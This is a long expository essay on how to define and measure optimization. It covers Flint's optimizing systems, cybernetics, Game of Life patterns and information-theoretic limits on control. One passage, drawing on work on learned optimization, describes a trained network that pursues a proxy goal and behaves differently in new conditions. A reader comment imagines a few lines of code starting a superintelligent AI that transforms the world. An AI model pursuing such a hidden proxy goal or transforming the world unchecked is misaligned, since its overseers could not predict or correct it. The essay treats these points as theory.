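Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be, while it still moves toward its target. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target without stopping it from optimizing.

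The ball in the valley recovers from a push in any direction, but it would no longer roll if someone turned it into a cube. Suppose we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the ball, the robot can lift it over. The robot makes the system more robust to obstacles but adds new ways to fail. Cutting a wire or flipping a single bit in its memory could disable it, and reversing one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

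Yudkowsky also considers Stockfish more of an optimizer than a rolling ball, but in *Optimization* he does so because supposing that Stockfish wants to win helps us predict the game. Flint ranks the ball with a robot above the ball alone because the pair can overcome more obstacles, whether or not anyone is trying to predict what they will do.

A tree has no separate part that does the optimizing. Flint imagines one in a sealed region 100 metres across, growing towards its maximum size. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree ends up with a different shape but still grows to full size. Many broadleaved trees can even grow a new trunk from a stump, though most pines can't. Natural selection explains how such a tree came to exist, but it isn't in the sealed region. The DNA is there, but it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and the cell needs the roots and leaves.

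| System | Recovers from | Separate part that optimizes? | How to change the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | A new estimate, within limits | Yes, the running code | Change a 2 in the slope formula to a 3 |
| Ball in a valley | Pushes | No | Reshape the valley |
| Ball with a robot | Pushes and barriers | Yes, the robot | Change a few memory cells |
| Tree | Lost leaves and branches | No | Change the DNA in all its cells |

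Whether a table of bouncing billiard balls is an optimizing system depends on the choice of target. Flint excludes it because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if a state includes the balls' speeds, the states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny part of the state space, and friction brings the table to one of them after any ordinary push. With those states as the target, the table is an optimizing system, though the target is uninteresting.

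He also excludes satellites, because a satellite pushed into a new orbit doesn't return to the old one. But later in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, which seems to be a slip. A pendulum clock is a better example, because its mechanism gradually restores the usual swing after a nudge.

The universe as a whole tends towards disorder, but nearly all its possible states are disordered. The target therefore fills almost the whole basin, and Flint calls the universe at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The same tendency eventually destroys every builder and tree. To allow for this, he suggests assuming an outside power supply, or considering only where a system goes within a given time.

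### The bottle cap and the liver

One way to find which part of a system is the optimizer is to compare the world with and without each part. Under this approach, a thing optimizes for some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were absent or did something random. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued against this approach in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), and he thought Yudkowsky's definition shared it.

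Filan's title comes from an example by Abram Demski. Suppose an open bottle carried in a rucksack is still full at the end of the day only once in 1,024 days, while a capped bottle is always still full. The cap then accounts for 10 bits of optimization towards keeping the water in. But the cap is just a rigid object, and its designer was the one who wanted the water to stay in the bottle.

Filan accepted that Yudkowsky has an answer, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any that mentions a target. But he was uneasy with it, since a system with complicated flaws might be easy to predict from its source code and still be an optimizer. He then gave the example of his liver, which has no such simple description. Without it he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could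 do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, since it removes toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

A commenter suggested calling the liver a health optimizer, since it affects the bank balance only through health. But the liver affects health only through particular chemical reactions, so the same reasoning would make it an optimizer of exactly those reactions. The commenter proposed ending this regress by penalizing complicated targets. For most people, "health" is much simpler than a list of reactions, although a doctor might find the list simple enough.

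The comparison can also miss a real optimizer. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. If Filan would win 60% of such games and Shin 99%, removing Filan improves his side's chances, so by this comparison he would appear to be trying to lose. One reader replied that Filan's real goal might be to win by himself, but admitted that it is hard to account for agents who are mistaken about their situation, as Filan is about Shin.

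Neither objection shows that the number of bits is wrong, since a full bottle would be unlikely without the cap and a healthy bank balance would be unlikely without the liver. The mistake is to conclude that something aims at a result just because the result depends on it.

### Whole systems or internal search

Flint argues that a bottle cap keeping water in a bottle isn't optimizing, because the water doesn't converge on anything. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but spilled water doesn't return, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. It would withstand far more kinds of interference than an ordinary cap, and the commenter thought this made it a genuine optimizer.

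Flint thinks a person working to make money forms an optimizing system together with the rest of the economy. He compares asking whether the person's liver is the optimizer in that system to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

This leaves unanswered a question that people sometimes need to answer, such as which part of a factory to replace if it keeps polluting a river despite every obstacle the inspectors create. Flint's notion of retargetability suggests a partial answer. A small change to the robot's memory can send the ball to a different place, while a small change to the ball can't. Similarly, some change to a person's brain might make her care about music instead of money, but no small change to her liver would. The page *Optimization* by the research group Dovetail allows such answers, because it uses the word "optimizer" where one can attribute the optimization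 to a particular region of the system.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A person searched for a good design for a bottle cap, but the cap is not an optimizer because it performs no search itself. They also exclude plants, which on their account only carry out rules of thumb that evolution selected.

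They care about the inside of a system because good behaviour can have more than one cause. Suppose developers train a neural network to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. One network might learn to look for doors and another to look for red things. Both would do equally well in training, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture they would go to different places. A test of behaviour reveals the difference only if it includes such a maze. Filan wanted a definition that would let people recognize an optimizer from its code without running it, and a definition based on internal search is a step in that direction.

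The drawback is that two systems can steer equally well while only one counts as an optimizer. A tree doesn't count, and neither does AlphaGo's policy network when it chooses strong moves without looking ahead. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect a coherent objective, but they write in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

It can also be hard to say whether a system represents its objective. Flint's program has a line that calculates (*x*² − 2)², but deleting it wouldn't change the estimates, because the later steps need only the slope. An ancient method for finding square roots doesn't use an objective. It repeatedly replaces *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*, and it reaches √2 from any positive starting value. By Flint's definition this is a more robust optimizing system than his own program, but it is doubtful whether it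 searches for anything. Filan wrote in a later review of his post that he knew of no definition that would let people identify optimizers from their mechanism.

The two answers suit different purposes. Knowing where the whole system goes and which disturbances it can withstand is enough to forecast what will happen to a river or a ball. But we need to know something about a system's internal workings, whether or not they include a search, to forecast what it will do in conditions nobody has tried.

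### Torpedoes, blood and pendulums

Scientists defined goals in terms of self-correction long before Flint. Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its current state and its goal.

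*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) applied this idea to both animals and machines. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose of its own. A clock serves its designer's purpose but has none of its own, because its hands aren't heading for any final position. A snake's strike at a frog has a purpose, but it is too fast for feedback to correct the snake's aim during the movement. A cat aims ahead of a running mouse, which requires prediction as well as feedback.

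They also described how feedback can fail. A machine that overcorrects swings past its goal by more each time and eventually misses it. They compared this to people with damage to a part of the brain called the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The square-root program fails in the same way when it starts at 23.

In 1947 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the Homeostat. As Peter Asaro describes in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, it had four connected units whose electrical currents settled into a pattern that resisted outside disturbances. If a current went too far out of range, a switch changed that unit's settings at random until the whole machine was stable again. Unlike an ordinary torpedo, the Homeostat could therefore recover from some changes to its own wiring.

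In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff looked for the mathematical pattern shared by such cases. Suppose a hunter sees a duck. The duck's initial position and speed affect both where it will be a second later and where the hunter aims. If her aim matches the duck's later position for a range of starting positions, her action is directed at hitting it. A single lucky shot wouldn't show this, because her aim would also have to match if the duck had started somewhere else.

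The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed this approach using two signs of a goal. As Mark Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to things that threaten to prevent the goal. Plasticity corresponds closely to Flint's basin of attraction, and persistence to his clause about disturbances. A standard example is the body's regulation of water in the blood. If the concentration rises much above or falls much below 90%, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, which brings the concentration back to about 90%.

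The trouble is that a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, and so is a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Nagel accepted that if every such system had a goal, the term would distinguish almost nothing. Bedau considers several conditions that might exclude them, some of them Nagel's own, and rejects each one:

| Extra condition | Why Bedau rejects it |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature meets it |
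| At least two independent forces restore the goal | A steel pendulum above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail it, since each responds only to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | Real goal-directed systems fail it, since they match each disturbance with an equal correction |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | The marble meets it, since breaking the bowl destroys the balance |

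Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value. Flint would accept the marble as an optimizing system, since the ball in a valley is one of his own examples. He thinks that ball and the ball with a robot lie on a continuous scale, so the useful question is how robust a system is. This seems reasonable for the word "optimizing", which people already apply to mindless processes, but it is less convincing as an account of what it means to have a goal.

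Bedau also raises the problem of faulty systems. Suppose a damaged thermostat keeps a room at 40 degrees when its owner wanted 20. Under Flint's definition, the target is 40, because that is the temperature the thermostat persistently restores. Someone forecasting the room's temperature should use that target, but repairing the thermostat requires knowing what it was meant to do.

*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a passage in which Nagel also raised a more basic difficulty. He left open whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis, and whether people might often classify the same system differently depending on their perspective and assumptions. He still considered the systems approach, which Bedau criticizes, the most reasonable.

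### Missing mice and impossible goals

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation to another object or event. Philosophers objected that the thing sought may not exist. A cat waiting outside a hole with no mouse in it may behave exactly as it would if there were one, but it can't be heading for a particular relation to a mouse that isn't there.

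Flint's definition gives only part of an answer. A garden with a cat and a mouse may be inside the basin of the states in which the cat has caught the mouse, while a garden with a cat but no mouse is outside it. The definition applies to whole systems, so it doesn't cover the further claim that the cat in the second garden *would* catch a mouse if there were one. That claim involves moving the cat from one system to another.

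Goals that nobody can reach are an even harder case. Someone might spend her life trying to build a perpetual-motion machine and overcome every obstacle except the laws of physics. No starting state leads to the target, so its basin is empty. By Flint's definition, she is not part of a system that optimizes for perpetual motion, although she may be part of one that reliably produces failed machines. Yudkowsky's measure can't score the outcome she wants either, because it never happens. Leaving out her goal would be a serious gap in a theory of what people want, but a theory of where the world ends up doesn't need to include it.

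The biologist Daniel McShea revived Nagel's two signs and proposed an explanation for them. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he argues that everything that seems to have a goal is moving inside a larger structure that directs it. For example, a torpedo moves through the sound coming from a ship, and that sound guides it wherever it starts and wherever a current carries it. The theory also makes the empty mouse hole less puzzling, because the cat may be following a smell that is there even though the mouse isn't.

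McShea later accepted that a ball in a bowl is slightly goal-directed. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges his theory and objects to its modeling living things on artifacts. The larger structure also can't be the whole explanation, because sea turtles use the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched, while driftwood in the same field goes where the current takes it. McShea grants that the turtle's brain is essential, but holds that information about where the beach is can come only from the field.

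### Optimizing systems in the Game of Life

To ask what the cat would do in another garden, we need a rule for moving it there. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) gives one for a very simple world. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is an endless grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead. The world contains only these cells, so anything resembling an agent has to be made of the same kind of cells as its surroundings.

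Krakovna and Kumar treat an agent as a pattern with finitely many live cells, and its environment as another pattern, which they call a context. They insert the agent into the context, with a one-cell border around it, and let the game run. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of contexts if the game reaches the target from every context in the set. The basin of attraction is the largest such set.

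They compare several well-known patterns with Flint's examples. A block, a square of four live cells, stays as it is, like a bottle cap. A glider moves diagonally across the board and, like the satellite, doesn't return to its old path after a collision. An eater destroys gliders that hit it and then regains its shape, provided the gliders arrive in the right place and not too close together. The board ends up with only the eater on it, so it resembles the ball in the valley. A hypothetical eater that could walk around looking for patterns to destroy would resemble the ball with a robot.

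Krakovna and Kumar handle disturbances by making them part of the context. A context might include a distant glider that will hit the agent after 500 steps. This keeps everything within the rules of the game, although they say that some disturbances from outside probably can't be represented this way.

After publishing the post, they discovered a problem with their definition. They had thought that the empty board was an optimizing system because a few scattered live cells soon die and leave it empty again. But scattered cells far from a block also die and leave only the block. By this criterion every finite pattern is an optimizing system, including the one that was supposed to resemble a bottle cap. A target can also be so broad that any pattern reaches it immediately.

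Both problems show how much depends on the way sizes are compared, which Krakovna and Kumar leave unresolved. They consider counting the states in a target, counting live cells, measuring the rectangle that contains them, and using the length of the shortest description, but find none of these clearly right. Flint leaves the same difficulty implicit in the word "small", while Yudkowsky's baseline at least makes the choice explicit.

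They define retargetability similarly. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change turns it into a pattern that is robust for that goal. Rotating a glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, can send them into any of the four quarters of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can make it produce different outputs.

This suggests that retargetability may conflict with robustness. If a small change to the computer's input gives it a new target, a stray glider that changes the input can do so too. But a system can have both properties if the disturbances it is likely to meet don't include the changes that would give it a new target. For example, a robot that accepts new instructions only with a long password is easy for its owner to retarget but unlikely to be retargeted by accident.

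The reviewer who called Flint's clause redundant also thought his definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, while an optimizing system may work in only one. Without that distinction, a spreading infection and runaway global warming fall under the same concept as an AI, although they call for very different precautions.

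The reviewer also preferred degrees of success to a target that a system either reaches or misses. Flint's own example of a person making money fits this criticism, since he notes that a bank balance has no upper limit and so no fixed point to reach. Dovetail's terminology avoids the problem by defining an optimizing system as one that moves up a given ordering of states. Its page on *Optimization* lists the distance climbed and the time taken as measures of strength, and adds robustness and retargetability only for systems that contain an optimizer. The definition covers the growing bank balance, but it also covers the lottery winner's, because it no longer requires the system to do equally well from a different start.

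## What narrowing the future requires in information and entropy

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that saves the world in position 1 and destroys it in position 0. Nobody knows which position it is in. Forcing it to 1 reduces two possible states to one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, so at least one bit of entropy has to go somewhere else. Yudkowsky suggests sending a single photon of waste heat into space, which matters to nobody, unlike the position of the switch.

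In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed a minimum for this waste heat. Erasing one bit releases at least

*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly a quarter of the energy of an average photon of heat radiation. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, which would be enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The bound therefore hardly ever limits what people do, since real switches and computers waste far more energy.

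The minimum exists because the laws of physics are reversible, so different starting states always lead to different final states. If the switch ends at 1 from both starting positions, something else has to end up different, such as the state of the photon.

### A ranking that ignores the heat

Suppose the photon has only two possible states, A and B. At the start we know it is in A, but the switch could be in either position. At the end the switch is at 1, but the photon could be in either state. Two combinations of photon state and switch position are possible at the start and two at the end, so the physical entropy stays at one bit (a wasteful mechanism would increase it). If we rank the combinations only by whether the world survives, the average optimization power rises from half a bit to one bit. In Yudkowsky's terms, the entropy relative to the preference ordering has fallen.

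He argues that optimization would be impossible for someone who cared as much about the waste heat as about everything else. Suppose she wants the switch at 1 and also the photon in A. Only one combination now meets her goal, and reversible physics can't turn two starting combinations into the same one. She succeeds half the time, the same as if she did nothing.

This argument depends on her not knowing where the switch starts. If she knows it is at 0, she can move it to 1 and leave the photon in A, so one starting combination leads to one final combination. The second law allows this because it limits how much she can narrow the possibilities, but not where she can move them.

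### Narrowing and moving

Yudkowsky's phrase about squeezing the future covers two changes. A process can narrow the distribution of outcomes, which lowers its entropy, or move the distribution into a region that was improbable under the baseline.

The wall of ten switches shows how an action can change which outcomes are likely without narrowing the distribution. If each switch is on with probability one tenth, the entropy is 4.69 bits and the chance of eight or more being on is about one in 2.7 million. Flipping every switch without looking leaves the entropy unchanged but raises that chance to 93%.

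A process can lower entropy substantially while exerting little optimization power. For example, a parcel might reach its address 90% of the time and otherwise end up in one of 1,048,576 equally likely places. A courier who guarantees delivery lowers the entropy by 2.47 bits but exerts only 0.15 bits of optimization power, because delivery was already likely.

Expected utility combines the two changes. Wentworth showed that maximizing it is the same as making the world easy to describe under a certain probability model *q*. As *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* recalls, one can split this task into reducing entropy and making the world look like the model:

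expected description length = H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*)

For harvests of 0, 3 and 4 tonnes, the model's probabilities were 4%, 32% and 64%. The two terms are then as follows:

| Plan | Entropy | Distance from the model | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.58 bits | 0.73 bits | 2.31 bits |
| Irrigate (3 tonnes) | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| New seed (0 or 4 tonnes) | 1 | 1.64 | 2.64 |
| Certain crop failure (0 tonnes) | 0 | 4.64 | 4.64 |

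Irrigation and the seed are equally far from the model, so irrigation is better only because its result is certain. A plan that is certain to end in crop failure also has no entropy in its outcome, but it is the worst plan.

### The value of looking

Some actions narrow the possibilities only if the controller can see what it is acting on. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can help. Let X be the initial state of a system and C the state of the controller, which determines its action. The mutual information I(X;C) is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for a blind controller, whose action doesn't depend on the state. For any controller,

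fall in entropy ≤ best blind reduction + I(X;C)

The simplest case is one random bit, such as a switch set randomly to 0 or 1. A controller that can only keep or flip the setting can't reduce the uncertainty without seeing the switch, because flipping a random switch leaves it random. If the controller sees the switch, it can make sure the setting ends at 1 by flipping it only when it is 0. If it can also set the switch directly to 1, it doesn't need to look.

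| Possible actions | Information about the switch | Final entropy | Where the entropy goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or flip, without looking | 0 bits | 1 bit | It stays in the switch |
| Keep or flip, with a perfect sensor | 1 | 0 | Into the controller's record |
| Keep or flip, with a sensor that errs 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.47 | Partly into the record |
| Set to one, without looking | 0 | 0 | Into waste heat |

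Choosing at random doesn't help a blind controller either. If a switch is at 1 nine times in ten, tossing a coin to decide whether to flip the switch raises the switch's entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd proved that no random mixture of blind actions reduces entropy more than the best single one.

Their 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof of the main theorem:

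1. After an observation *c*, the controller's remaining uncertainty about the system is H(X|*c*).
2. It then takes an action, as a blind controller would if it started from that narrower distribution. The action can therefore remove at most the best blind reduction.
3. Averaged over all observations, the final entropy given the observation is at least H(X|C) minus the best blind reduction.
4. Someone who doesn't know the observation is at least as uncertain about the final state, so the same lower bound applies to the final entropy itself.
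5. Subtracting that bound from H(X) gives H(X) − H(X|C), which is the mutual information, plus the best blind reduction.

The second step explains why the "best blind reduction" is the largest that any blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, not just the one the controller faces.

A game in *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, shows the difference. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters her own string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy, and she may see some of the computer's bits before choosing.

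| Bits she sees | Final entropy | Fall in entropy | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The best blind reduction is one bit, which she would achieve if the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111 and she always entered 11111. From the actual starting distribution, entering 11111 blindly lowers the entropy by only 0.06 bits. The table also shows that the theorem limits the total reduction, not the reduction from each additional bit of information. The first bit she sees lowers the entropy by less than a tenth of a bit, and the fifth lowers it by 2.83 bits.

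Information alone is not enough. If she sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each, her action shares five bits of information with the computer's string but doesn't reduce the entropy at all.

### Does optimization require a model?

According to the post, the theorem is interesting because it lets us infer something about what a system contains from what it does. If a system reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, it must have information about its environment. Earplugs reduce noise without such information. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave, so their internal state depends closely on the sound outside. The post describes mutual information as probably necessary for having a model of the world, but not sufficient.

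The inference works only when we know how much a blind policy could have reduced entropy. It also applies only to reductions in entropy, so although the person who flips ten switches without looking makes a very rare outcome likely, the theorem doesn't imply that she knows anything about the switches' current positions. She does need to know that they are usually off, but that is knowledge of the distribution, not the state.

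In some systems, no blind controller can reduce entropy. One of Touchette and Lloyd's examples is the logistic map, *x*ₙ₊₁ = *r x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), a formula whose values vary irregularly for some settings of *r*. When *r* is 3.7825, each step moves nearby values apart by a factor of about 1.5 on average, which adds 0.59 bits of uncertainty. A controller can hold the values near 0.7356 by slightly adjusting *r*, but only if it gathers at least 0.59 bits of information per step. To keep *x* within an interval 0.01 wide, it must measure *x* to within about 0.0066.

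Touchette and Lloyd tested this limit by simulating thousands of trajectories. The controlled values never stayed in a narrower interval than the theorem allows, and they came close to the limit when the sensor only rounded its readings. The controller did noticeably worse when the sensor had random noise. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results for controllers that observe and act repeatedly, and for living cells, where the number of signalling events limits how steady a cell can keep its number of molecules.

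W. Ross Ashby stated a related principle, the law of requisite variety, in 1956. Suppose a regulator faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and that the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes. There will then be at least *D*/*R* possible outcomes. With 32 disturbances and four responses, for example, at least eight outcomes remain, or 3 bits of variety.

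We can get the same figure from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. No single response gives two disturbances the same outcome, so a controller that can't sense the disturbance can't reduce the uncertainty. A controller with four responses can share at most 2 bits of information with the system, so if the 32 disturbances are equally likely, at least 3 of the original 5 bits of uncertainty remain. But the theorem depends on how much information a regulator uses to choose its responses, not just on how many it has, as Ashby's law does. A regulator with 32 responses and no sensor has all the variety that Ashby's law requires, but it can't reduce the uncertainty.

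### Where the entropy goes

Flint's builders turn scattered materials into a house from many different starting arrangements. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, also from December 2025, Daniel C uses a similar example and points out that this convergence can't include everything. If the builders' chamber is sealed, each of its microscopic states still leads to a different final state. The target is small only if we describe the house and leave out the heat in the air.

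Daniel C lists three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of one part of the world without reducing the total. Suppose the agent has a notebook and wants a switch to be at 1. It can set the switch to 1 and release heat. If the notebook is blank, it can copy the switch's position into it and then flip the switch if necessary. If the notebook already records the position, the agent can use that record to decide whether to flip the switch.

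| Method | Entropy of switch | Entropy of notebook | Entropy of surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | 1 → 0 bits | 0 → 0 bits | Rises by at least 1 bit | Doesn't fall |
| New record | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Existing record | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the last row, the switch and the notebook each start with one bit of entropy, but their joint entropy is only one bit because they always agree. Using the record removes this agreement and leaves the joint entropy at one bit. Daniel C notes that the second method can be split into making a record and then using it, so the existing record is like a measurement already made.

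These entropies depend on a probability distribution, and therefore on what somebody believes. Daniel C finds this unsatisfactory for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door. The demon has to record what it does. If it has filled 600 of its 1,000 bits of memory, it can remove up to 400 more bits of entropy from the gas, and this limit shouldn't depend on what an observer believes about its memory.

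In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) use algorithmic entropy, which avoids this dependence. The algorithmic entropy of a state is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. If the demon's 600 bits alternate between 0 and 1, a short program can replace them and free most of the memory. By the same method, an agent could compress its waste heat before releasing it, as long as the heat still had a pattern.

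The length of the shortest program depends on which computer runs it, although Daniel C cites an argument that this matters little for realistic computers. A bigger problem in practice is that no general procedure can find the shortest program. A demon whose memory contains the digits of pi might never notice the pattern, and would then run out of room as if the digits were random. Algorithmic entropy gives an objective limit, but how close an agent can get to it depends on what the agent can compute.

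### What a password unlocks

In 2023 Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. He measured optimization by giving a system a random goal and calculating how much one could learn about that goal from the outcome. A system that always produces the same outcome scores zero, however narrow that outcome is. His measure is therefore closer to Flint's retargetability than to a fall in entropy.

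If a switch starts in a random position and a system can only keep or flip it, a system that can't see the switch scores zero bits of optimization, because the switch ends up random whatever the goal is. A system that sees the switch can put it in the position the goal requires, and scores one bit. Wentworth conjectured that *n* bits of observation can never add more than *n* bits of optimization.

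The replies led him to a counterexample. Suppose a computer accepts a one-million-bit message only with the right 50-bit password. Someone who has to guess the password can transmit about a billionth of a bit on average, while someone who has seen it can transmit all one million bits. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) points out that real locks work this way, from bank passwords to safe combinations.

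A similar lock shows why this doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the right password erases a file of one million random bits. A blind guess lowers the entropy by about a billionth of a bit on average, and knowing the password lowers it by a million bits. But the theorem uses the best blind reduction over all starting distributions, including one in which the password is known. That reduction is a million bits, so the limit is 1,000,050 bits. Wentworth's conjecture failed because it compared the observer with a blind system facing the actual distribution, in which the password is unknown.

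One reader thought the lock example was a cheat because most of the world doesn't respond to a secret code. Another comment gave a counterexample from the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Knowing which catalyst to use takes few bits, yet it lets people make enormous amounts of food and explosives. A reader answered that this is knowledge of the laws of nature rather than the state of the world. To use the catalyst, a chemist still has to know that each tank contains the right gas. The distinction seems right, and it suggests that the theorem leaves out a great deal of useful knowledge, because it takes the effects of each action as given and counts only information about the state.

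dr s also asked what such a lock would need in a reversible world. It can't simply copy a message over whatever the target contained before, because that would destroy information. It has to swap the two, so the target's old contents end up where the message was. In dr s's model, which is a string of bits, even comparing one bit of the password takes two "fuel" bits with known values, and the lock can't rely on those values afterwards. The password lets its owner direct a large amount of order, but somebody had to prepare that order beforehand.

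### Losing bits over a distance

In 2022 Wentworth had argued that bits of optimization can only be lost over a distance, in either space or time. He compared what an optimizer actually does with a reference distribution, such as random output, and measured the difference by relative entropy. Suppose its output A affects the world only through a chain of intermediate steps, and each step responds to the one before it in the same way in both cases. If M is the next step, we can write the total difference in two ways:

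D(A and M together) = D(A) + 0

D(A and M together) = D(M) + something that is never negative

The first line contains a zero because M responds to A in the same way in both cases. So D(M) is at most D(A), and the same argument applies to every later step.

Suppose someone passes a yes-or-no instruction through three people, each of whom mishears it 10% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, the original instruction carries one bit of optimization. After one person, 0.53 bits are left, after two 0.32, and after three 0.20.

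One comment on his post gives the example of an online game that accepts 10,000 button states per second, so a player can make 36 million binary choices in an hour. If she can reliably make everybody in the game fall over at once, random button presses must have had at least one chance in 2^36,000,000 of doing so. A commenter objected that the natural reference for an absent player is no button presses. Any press would then have zero probability under the reference, making the relative entropy infinite and the limit useless.

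Another reader imagined sending a few lines of code that start a superintelligent AI, which then transforms the world. The reader pointed out that this takes few bits, since random typing has some small chance of producing the same lines. Someone agreed in a reply, but added that the sender can't also choose the AI's target without supplying more bits.

Suppose a controller looks at a random switch and flips it only when it is at 0. It flips half the time, so its actions taken alone look exactly like coin tosses and carry zero bits. Yet the switch always ends at 1, which is one bit of narrowing. This doesn't break Wentworth's proof, because the proof assumes that each action leads to the same distribution of outcomes as it would if chosen at random. A random flip would leave the switch at 0 or 1 with equal probability, but this controller's flips always leave it at 1. To apply his limit here,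 we have to count the controller's actions together with what it observed.

Most of these results are about probabilities and would apply equally to a controller that always destroyed the world:

| Result | What it limits | Role of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound | Waste heat from erasing a bit | None |
| Touchette and Lloyd's theorem | Fall in entropy | None |
| Law of requisite variety | Reduction in the number of outcomes | None, unless someone names the good outcomes |
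| Wentworth's conjecture (false) | How closely the outcome follows a random goal | Goals vary, but no goal is better than another |
| Loss over a distance | Difference from a reference distribution | None, but it limits the bits scored under any ranking |

The last row connects the two kinds of result. If a distant process reliably hits a target, the optimizer's output must carry at least as many bits as the target's surprisal under the reference, whichever outcomes the target contains. This limit doesn't apply to the value of those outcomes. Forcing Yudkowsky's switch to 1 takes one bit. If the world had an even chance of survival, its survival a century later also counts for at most one bit, however much depends on it.

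## Steering compared with intelligence as the achievement of goals

Setting Yudkowsky's world-saving switch correctly takes one bit of optimization, whether someone works out which way to push it or a falling book knocks it into place. Bits of optimization describe the outcome, not how cleverly anyone brought it about. The best-known formal definition of intelligence starts with the agent instead of the outcome.

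### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what earlier definitions by psychologists and AI researchers had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
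- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

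In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "zero" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. It can learn the game from the rewards without any explanation, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

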